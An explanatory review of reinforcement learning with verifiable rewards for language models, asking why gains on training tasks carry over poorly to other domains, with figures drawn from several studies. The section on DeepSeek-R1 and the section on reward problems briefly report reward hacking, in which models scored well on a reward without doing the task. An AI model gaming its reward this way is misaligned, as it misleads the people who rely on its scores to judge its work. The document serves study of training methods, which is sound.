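# Why reinforcement learning in language models transfers poorly: reward signals, policy gradients and training length

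## Learning from checkable answers, and three explanations for its limits

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing until it can continue a passage plausibly. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can do the scoring, because a sum has a known result or a piece of code comes with tests. RLVR usually makes models much better at the kind of problem they practised on, but the results on other kinds of problem are far less consistent. Some gains carry over, some don't, and some models get worse. Researchers disagree about why the results vary.

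*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Previously, answers were usually scored by a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences. The Tulu 3 team replaced that network with a verification function, and acknowledged earlier work that had done the same for mathematics alone. The method spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its R1 model. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) dates the wave of interest to R1 and OpenAI's slightly earlier o1.

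*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a strikingly simple training method. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly to a model trained only to predict text, skipping the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to judge outputs in this run because, during long training, models had learned to score well on them without doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. The released R1 went through several more stages of SFT and RL, so R1-Zero is the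 cleaner example of the method.

### From a group of attempts to an update

The base model is the model before RL starts, though in many studies it has already had SFT. Training then repeats a loop. The software picks a problem and samples several complete attempts at it, called rollouts, from the current model. A verifier, often a few lines of code, compares each final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, meaning how far its score is above or below a baseline, and changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next round samples from the changed model. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from its own current output, not from text written by people or other models.

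Suppose the model makes eight rollouts on one problem and two of them reach the right answer. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. With that mean as the baseline, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The advantages add up to zero, so the group shifts probability from the six failures to the two successes.

In symbols, the update follows the policy gradient:

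∇J(θ) = E[ A(q, a) · ∇ log π(a | q) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J for its average reward, q for a problem, a for a rollout, π(a | q) for the probability the model gives that rollout, and A for the advantage. E is the average over problems and over rollouts from the current model. Lambert explains the two factors in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the rollout more likely, and the other factor measures how good the rollout was. A positive value moves the parameters in that direction, a negative value moves them in the opposite direction, and zero leaves them unchanged.

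Using the group's own mean as the baseline is the idea behind group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the R1 work and in most of the research on transfer. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the group of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so dividing by it turns +0.75 and −0.25 into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert explains that this division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers drop it for that reason, though doing so weakens the signal from the hardest problems, where a single rollout in the group may have found the answer. GRPO usually clips the update once a rollout's probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time. It can also penalize KL divergence, a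 measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy.

When all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a coding-agent run in which, for 43.8% of groups, all eight rollouts had the same pass-or-fail outcome. GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. In the example, a false step that the model later corrected gets the same +0.75 as the insight that solved the problem, and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line gets −0.25 throughout. This happens because an outcome reward scores only the final answer. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps, but someone has to build a judge for them.

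### What counts as a gain that carries over

The common yardstick is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k rollouts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). One samples n rollouts, counts the c correct ones, and works out the chance that k of the n, drawn without replacement, include a correct one:

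pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The group of eight with two successes has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, about 0.79. The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.75⁴, gives 0.68, and estimates of this form are too low on average.

At large k, pass@k measures coverage, the range of problems the model can solve given many tries. Coverage and accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is above 99%. If training leaves it solving one of them 90% of the time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@100 falls to 50%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both falls and rises in coverage in real models. Researchers still disagree about what the falls imply about the base model.

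Transfer is a change that training causes in a model's performance on problems unlike those it trained on. The standard label for such problems, out-of-distribution (OOD), covers at least three quite different tests.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses matched training and test problems to measure three kinds of transfer. The first is to harder versions of the same task, where the model must extend a known procedure. For example, it trains on counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form, and is tested on a dodecagon. The second is to new combinations of known skills. In one case, the model trains on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials, and must then find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The third is to problems where the practised approach no longer works well and the model needs a different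 one.

Transfer to new domains is a different kind of test. Hu and colleagues train on mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive questions (law, finance, medicine) and test on the others. A legal question may require nothing that training on mathematics taught, so an unchanged score there is not the same kind of failure as getting stuck on dodecagons. Such tests are useful in large part because they show whether training made the model worse in other domains.

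### The explanations and their rivals

The first explanation is that the reward is at fault, in one of three ways. It may be too sparse, with success so rare that few groups of answers contain any difference in reward to learn from. It may be wrong, so that answers can satisfy it without being right. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL post-training, the training score stayed at 0.50 for this reason while true exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Or the reward may not depend on the reasoning, so that a general method, a shortcut that happens to work on the training problems, and a lucky guess all score the same. This last problem bears most directly on transfer, because a shortcut can get full reward throughout training and fail only when the problems change.

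The optimisation explanation applies even when every score is correct. Many changes to a model's parameters would raise its reward on the training problems, but they don't all have the same effect on other problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this can be treated as a separate cause because the source of the reward defines what counts as good, while the optimiser determines how advantages are estimated and how far the model may move in one update.

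Cheng and colleagues model a rollout as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their account, RL makes strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely, and this change spreads to a new problem in proportion to how similar the model's internal representation of it is to those of the training problems. The strategies with the most support survive, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. If one of the surviving strategies suits the new problem, the model can improve on it without training on it. If none does, the model gets worse at something it could do before. On one programming question, for example, the base model's 16 rollouts used three different approaches, while the trained model's 16 all used one. This narrowing may be harmless for that question, but the same shift can remove a strategy that another task needs.

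A third possible explanation is that models are trained for too few or too many steps. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), which cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before the model has had time to explore and learn anything new. The same paper describes the opposite problem, in which the model favours a few solutions so strongly that it stops exploring. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains widened during training and then levelled off, which they interpreted as overfitting. Training that continues after the measure of interest has stopped improving counts as overtraining, so whether a run is too long depends on the measure chosen. A model can still be improving in the training domain after it has stopped improving in every other domain.

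Training length is also hard to compare across studies because steps differ in size. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and the models of Cheng and colleagues for 200, a 52-fold difference. But each R1-Zero step used 512 rollouts, while each of theirs used 8,192. R1-Zero therefore used about 5.3 million rollouts in total and their models about 1.6 million, a little more than a threefold difference.

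Two rival explanations, if true, would make the discussion above partly irrelevant. The first is that the base model lacks the skills that the new problems require, and RLVR cannot supply them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known statement of this view. It reports that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths, and that six RLVR algorithms performed similarly. If this view is right, RLVR does only "sharpening", which shifts probability towards solutions the base model already has, and the remedy is a better base model or imitation of a stronger teacher.

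The other rival explanation is faulty measurement. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, argues that reported reasoning gains should be treated as provisional until studies control for side effects, such as models becoming less willing to abstain and following instructions less closely. Either side effect could distort a transfer score. A model that starts guessing at hard questions it used to decline will gain a few points without knowing more, while one that stops following the answer format will lose points even on questions it can still solve.

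Hu and colleagues report that a model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher than 3%, so the grader most likely could not read the model's answers either before or after training. If so, the drop is very weak evidence about medical reasoning.

Each of the five accounts predicts a different effect on transfer when a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. The table lists these predictions.

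| Account | Clean the reward | Make the reward denser | Change the optimiser | Train longer | Change the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward quality | Better, if the reward was wrong | Better, if it was sparse or did not cover the reasoning | Little change | Better if the reward is only sparse, worse if it is wrong | Better where the new model succeeds more often |
| Optimisation | Little change | Little change | Transfer changes although the reward does not | The same shift goes further | Changes with the strategies the model already prefers |
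| Training length | Little change | Same result in fewer steps | Best stopping point moves | Better if the run was too short, worse if too long | Best stopping point moves |
| Missing skills | No change | No change, unless the extra reward teaches the missing steps | No change | Gains level off | Better once the model has the skill |
| Faulty measurement | No real change | No real change | No real change | Score drifts with answer length or format | Score shifts with the model's answering habits |

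The last column is the weakest test because changing the base model changes its skills, success rate, preferred strategies and formatting together. The conclusion also depends on which measure is used. When Hu and colleagues replaced their 1.5-billion-parameter base model with a Llama model and trained both on mathematics, the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains barely changed (4.94 points against 5.06), and they concluded that weak generalisation is inherent in the method. But out-of-domain performance fell by 1.81 points with the original model and rose by 1.41 with the Llama model.

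The choice of training problems is also a cause, though the table has no column for it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a string function and an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. On unseen functions of the trained type, the model reached about 90% accuracy, mostly by working backwards through the code. On harder versions, it often dropped that method and tried digits by brute force. Its accuracy was 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

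The verifier accepted answers from either method, so the problem seems to be that the reward ignored the reasoning. But when Pang and Wang added functions with exactly one valid input to the training mix, keeping the same base model and outcome-based checking, the model worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model lacked the skill. It also means that a reward based only on the answer can work better or worse depending on the training problems.

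### Why the accounts overlap

When a model rarely succeeds at a task, several rows of the table apply at once. The reward is sparse, because all the attempts in most groups receive the same reward. The run is also short, because more rollouts would produce more successes. And anyone who sampled the base model only a few dozen times would conclude that it lacked the skill.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows that RL can fail to strengthen a skill that a model has but rarely uses. The study trained very small models on an artificial puzzle world in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and after two failed attempts it is better to switch to a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the models' original training text showed that switch. When it appeared in one of 232 such decisions or fewer,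 none of 90 RL runs learned it. Because the key kept earning rewards, RL reduced the small probability that the base models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times the budget, however, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch, so the earlier failures at that level did not show that the skill was missing.

The expected number of groups in which at least one rollout makes the switch and wins, computed from the base model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. A run with about 35 such groups expected had an even chance of success. If one rollout in a thousand succeeds, reaching that number takes some 4,400 groups of eight. A base model that succeeds twice as often needs roughly half as many, and a longer run can reach the threshold by sampling more groups. Changes of optimiser and learning rate moved the threshold. The base model,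 the length of the run and the optimiser therefore all affect the same event, so changing any of them can appear to solve the problem. The figure of 35 comes from this puzzle and models of at most 85 million parameters, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. The reasoning should apply more widely, because any method that learns only from differences within a group learns nothing until a group contains such a difference.

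Work on ordinary language models has the same ambiguity. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that RLVR is less effective when a task is too hard for the model beforehand, and generalises better than SFT once the model has a basic rate of success. "Too hard" could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it shows the skill too rarely for the budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats these two explanations as one. In its example, RL might lift a model from 10% to 80% on a set of mathematics problems but can do nothing with a model at 0%. It presents this as a ceiling on skill, but the reason it gives, that all the advantages would be zero, is about the reward.

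Extra compute distinguishes some of these cases. It can allow training to reinforce a correct but rare solution, whereas with a faulty verifier, every further step strengthens whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. But extra compute cannot prove that a skill is absent. If the base model produces a solution once in 100,000 rollouts, about 99 of every 100 samples of 1,024 rollouts will not contain it.

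## Comparisons of trained models: where gains carry over

The simplest way to study transfer is to give a trained model and its base model the same tests and compare the scores. Researchers have done this for dozens of models, across subjects, levels of difficulty and interactive environments. They mostly find that gains shrink as the tests become less like the training problems. They agree much less about which subjects improve and which get worse. Some of the largest reported changes probably come from how models format their answers.

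### Mathematics, code, law and finance

Hu and colleagues presented the widest comparison in 2026, at the ICLR conference. They started from 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ended with 18 that had gone through RL on publicly disclosed data. They tested each model and its base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in knowledge-intensive subjects, including one on checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

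The direction of that gap is fairly consistent, but its size is not. Of the 18 models, 13 did better in their training domain than outside it. Eight got worse in their own domain, and the average in-domain gain depends on two models from one project, Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30 and 25 points. Without those two, the average change is −0.2 points in-domain and −3.7 elsewhere.

Their base models also score suspiciously low. The 7-billion-parameter model solves 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, but 10.4% of the comparable HumanEval. After RL it solves 76.8% of MBPP. Much of that gain probably comes from the model learning to format its code in a way the grader accepts.

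Some of the losses also look odd. A Skywork model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where guessing would score about 50% because every claim is either supported or refuted. For a finance-trained model, Fino1-8B, the paper's text gives a fall from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, but the per-task results give 32.6% and 12.8%. The text almost certainly misplaces the decimal points. The correction matters because 32.6% is about what guessing would score with three possible answers, so the grader could probably parse the base model's answers. The trained model's 12.8% is well below that, which suggests that training introduced the formatting problem.

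Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. They call mathematics and code "structured" because they have definite steps and formal rules, and law and finance "unstructured" because they need background knowledge and judgement. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on code, while models trained only on code gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. Across all models trained on mathematics, code or both, scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by 0.27 points. Transfer in the opposite direction looked strong. Models trained on unstructured domains gained 21.40 points on mathematics and 12.16 on code, which Hu and colleagues explain by arguing that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning.

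The per-task scores barely support that last claim. Only four of the models had trained on neither mathematics nor code, and the two finance models among them got worse at competition mathematics. One dropped from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024. The big improvement was in NVIDIA's Nemotron, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on the same test, supposedly through RL on following instructions. A jump of that size probably came from other training NVIDIA did between the base model and the released one.

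The study's own training runs are better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with GRPO separately on each of the three domains, using 40,000 problems and the same settings each time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ten of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Mathematics run | Code run | Knowledge run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
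| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
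| FinBen (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

None of the three runs produced a statistically significant gain across its out-of-domain tests as a whole. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code did not help with mathematics, contrary to what the open models seemed to show. The knowledge run improved slightly at mathematics and got worse in its own domain, even though its training reward rose by 71%.

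The knowledge-intensive losses are also almost all in FinBen and MedQA. Law scores barely moved in any run, and PubMedQA rose in all three, so the losses are narrower than "structured reasoning does not transfer to unstructured subjects" suggests. Every run had these losses, including the one trained on knowledge questions. Something the runs shared, such as the starting model, the optimiser or the way models phrase answers after RL, explains that better than the subject of the training problems.

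To support the structural account, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 test problems. They labelled each step of its reasoning (planning, executing, verifying and so on) and compared the mix of labels between domains. On their measure, where zero means identical mixes, mathematics and code were 0.18 apart, mathematics and knowledge 0.29, and code and knowledge 0.69. Yet the code run lost less than the mathematics run on FinBen and gained more on PubMedQA. If this distance governed transfer, the code run should have damaged knowledge scores the most.

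A grossly faulty reward is unlikely to have caused the poor transfer, at least in these runs. Hu and colleagues checked 100 training examples by hand and found the reward correct for 94% in mathematics, 99% in code and 97% in knowledge. This check does not show whether the reward encouraged methods that work only on the training problems.

They also saved the mathematics model every 100 steps. The in-domain gain grew from 1.74 points at step 100 to 4.72 at step 1,200, while the out-of-domain loss grew from 0.31 to 1.47. These figures call for caution because two of the study's models, both trained on mathematics for one epoch (one pass through the data) and apparently with the same recipe, score 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. That 14.5-point difference is several times larger than the effects under study. The most likely reason seems to be a change of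 grader or prompt between the two evaluations.

### The same problems, two base models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which Huan and colleagues had assembled for an earlier comparison of RL with imitation. Both models improved on AIME 2024, Qwen from 14.3% to 33.1% and Gemma from 25.9% to 28.4%. But on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. On ACPBench, a test of planning, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% while Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a tool-use test, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Both got worse at following precise instructions and on two safety benchmarks.

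Whether mathematics training transfers to planning therefore depends on the model. Gemma had also been through instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, before RL began, while Qwen3-14B-Base had not. On CoQA, which asks short questions about a passage, Qwen rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, about where Gemma began. Qwen's planning score after RL was still below Gemma's score before RL. Part of what counts as transfer in Qwen may therefore be RL teaching it to answer a question and stop, which Gemma already did.

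Two of Qwen's failures show how different the losses can be. In the tool-use test, the base model made one correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request, but then invented further turns of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader failed it. This fault matters in a model that has to work with software, but it isn't a loss of reasoning. In a test of spotting false statements, the trained model gave a properly formatted but wrong answer. It accepted that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the passage it was given dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s.

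The training mix also had a large effect. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems, its AIME 2024 score after RL was 46.2% instead of 33.1%. Its planning score rose to 72.1%, while its tool-use score fell slightly further. The 13-point difference on AIME is far larger than the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains that Hu and colleagues set out to explain.

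They also trained both models by SFT on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Their Qwen model then reached 63.0% on AIME 2024, well above any RL result, but its scores fell on ten of the 14 other benchmarks. Gemma's scores fell on all 14. Forgetting on this scale is one reason researchers often describe RL as the gentler method, but the evaluation may exaggerate the difference. Both SFT models scored 0.0% on a science test that cut off responses at 4,096 tokens. The researchers ran these models with long reasoning switched on, so many responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

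### Accuracy against coverage

All of these scores count single attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, started the argument over whether RL adds anything new by allowing k attempts per problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. For mathematics, they used models that another group had trained with GRPO on two standard problem sets, GSM8K and MATH, and sampled up to about 1,024 attempts per problem from each model and its base. The trained models scored higher at k = 1. As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

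A model given hundreds of attempts can reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. The samples are small, but luck clearly does not account for most of the problems solved. The base models also overtook the trained models in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions could often solve a wider range of problems than the base model, which is why Yue and colleagues treat such distillation as a source of new reasoning.

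Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on a wider set of tasks, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Each cell shows the percentage score before and after RL on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
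| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but several of the falls are tiny. Each AIME paper has 30 problems, and Qwen's drop on the 2024 paper amounts to two of them, which the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. Its rise on the 2025 paper also amounts to two problems, which the trained model solved 24 times and once. A significance test gives p = 0.5 for each change, so neither can be distinguished from chance. Near-perfect coverage on GPQA-Diamond is uninformative because the test is multiple choice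 and a thousand guesses would almost always include the right answer.

BoxNet, which requires a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets, provides stronger evidence of transfer. Both models solved many more of its 100 puzzles after training on mathematics alone. On one puzzle, Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Gemma's accuracy still fell, because the 1,011 correct answers it gained on 14 newly solved puzzles were outweighed by the 2,819 it lost on the 16 puzzles it could solve both before and after RL.

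Some losses of coverage are just as definite. One CodeContests problem asks for a sum over up to 100,000 inputs, and Qwen's base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of the model's programs were too slow, a drop too large to be explained by chance in sampling.

The two sets of results are consistent if RL's effect depends on how many problems the base model could already solve. The base models already covered between 67% and 98% of the problems on the mathematics tests, which left limited room to gain, but only 34% and 16% on BoxNet. ProRL, a study of prolonged training, also reports its largest gains in coverage where the base model started low. The claim that RL can only narrow what a model solves at practical budgets is therefore false as a general rule. The BoxNet results don't refute the narrower claim that RL draws only on what the base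 model has. A base model that fails a puzzle in all 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.29%, so RL may have amplified something rare.

### Harder questions and unfamiliar environments

Benchmarks from different subjects differ in too many ways to show how far a gain carries over. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, by Lu and colleagues, uses problems whose differences are easier to describe. Each question gives a complete network of ten yes-or-no variables, with the probabilities linking them, and asks for one probability. An association question asks how likely one variable is after observing another. An intervention question asks what happens if someone forces a variable to take a certain value, and a counterfactual question asks what would have happened had a variable been different, given what was observed. Lu and colleagues trained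 Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one type of question at a time and tested them on all three types.

At 7 and 32 billion parameters, RL transferred to the other question types better than SFT did, and the gap between trained and untrained types generally narrowed as the models grew. RL failed at 3 billion parameters. Before training, the 3-billion model tried to work through the probabilities step by step and almost always made a mistake. After training, it mostly stated an answer without calculating. RL failed on counterfactual questions at every size. Even after training, the models didn't attempt the standard method for these questions, and adding that method to the instructions made little difference.

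The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because the RL models wrote out their reasoning, while the SFT models in the main experiments learned to give the probability directly. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model given neither kind of training beat the SFT model of the same size when it reasoned in writing. Much of RL's lead therefore came from allowing the model to reason. RL still clearly improved the reasoning models, which made fewer derivation and arithmetic errors and shifted towards summing out one or two variables at a time.

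Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied multi-step tasks in five environments: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft), doing chores in a text-based household (ALFWorld) and moving through a grid world (BabyAI). They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded before training.

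Training only on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. In WebShop, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks from 17.4% to 77.5%, compared with 81.4% when the model trained on hard tasks. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement that came from training on hard ones. The share was lowest in SearchQA, perhaps because its hard questions require better searching as well as familiarity with the interface. In the other environments, a model that learns which commands work and what the responses mean has probably learned most of what the hard tasks require.

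Changing the environment removes that advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 points on average in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. The 3-billion-parameter model gained about 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Some pairs of training and test environments did much better than average. For example, training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box, as the base model had.

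Training on BabyAI instead cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and they think the model came to depend on the list. If so, the reward never penalised this dependence, because relying on the list worked throughout training. But the same training, with the same lists, raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so the explanation must be at least incomplete.

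Models trained on two environments in succession usually kept what they had learned. One that moved from WebShop to TextCraft still scored 86.3% in WebShop, down from 86.5%. But the order of training made a large difference to scores in unseen environments. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score 15.6 points higher on TextCraft, and 10 points higher on ALFWorld, than training in the reverse order. The tasks, rewards and algorithm were the same in both cases, so reward quality alone cannot explain how well a model transfers.

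### Training at company scale

These experiments are tiny compared with the leading companies' training runs, and many people hope that transfer improves when training is broad enough. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December 2026 lecture, Lambert says large runs use about a million environments and more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek's R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model released in October 2026. Lambert estimates that the ratio was about four for Inkling 2 Small, released in November. GPU-hours overstate the shift somewhat, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when generating rollouts. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026.

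The training tasks have also changed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes one day of a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, while the median mathematics and science rollout took seven minutes and a single turn. Most published studies of transfer train models on single-turn problems.

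The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), says AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skill. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether this will work and gives reasons for doubt. Computer use is easy to check, for example by confirming that an order went through, yet progress there has been slower than in coding. Patel explains this by saying that a task must also be "grindable", so that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. Winning an election or founding a company can't be repeated that way. If skill from grindable tasks transferred freely, it would matter little that other tasks aren't grindable, so slow progress on computer use is some evidence against strong transfer. The evidence is weak because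 Patel also names other causes, such as the scarcity of good visual data in pretraining.

Patel also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained at a short context length may degrade when used at a longer one. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not carry over to long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, since the remark concerns how much text a model can handle and would apply to any form of training.

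Whatever limits transfer in small experiments did not stop frontier models from improving sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that frontier models scored under 1%, while people could solve every environment. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

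It is unclear how much of that rise RL caused. With the same model, the adapted setup alone raised the score by 30 points. The companies also replaced their pretrained models between March and November. Once the benchmark was public, they could have built training environments resembling it, which would make the test much less out-of-distribution than it looks.

Companies' training recipes also make transfer harder to identify. Before RL begins, companies now put models through "mid-training" on worked reasoning, and Lambert doubts that a true base model, with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists. Several companies also train a separate specialist for each domain and then distil them into one final model. If that model is good at both law and code, it may have learned each from a different specialist, without any transfer between the two.

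### What varies together

Smaller studies have the same problem in a milder form. Even the careful ones change several possible causes at once.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varies together |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 18 open models | The tests | Training data, reward, algorithm, length and any other training between the base model and the release |
| Hu and colleagues, single-domain runs | Base model, algorithm, number of problems | Subject, verifier, the base model's initial success rate |
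| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen and Gemma | Problems, reward, algorithm, steps | Pretraining, instruction tuning, initial success rate |
| Lu and colleagues, three model sizes | Questions, reward, algorithm | Model size, training steps |
| Xi and colleagues, five environments | Algorithm, base model within each size | Task, density of the reward, feedback, number of turns |
| Company models | Little that is public | Everything above, plus distillation and targeted practice |

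The single-domain runs don't isolate the effect of subject matter, because the verifier and the amount the model had to learn changed too. Code had to pass every unit test, whereas a knowledge answer had to match a reference string. Reward rose by 9.7% during the mathematics run and by 71.0% during the knowledge run. If the knowledge run transfers differently, the cause could be the subject, the verifier or the amount learned.

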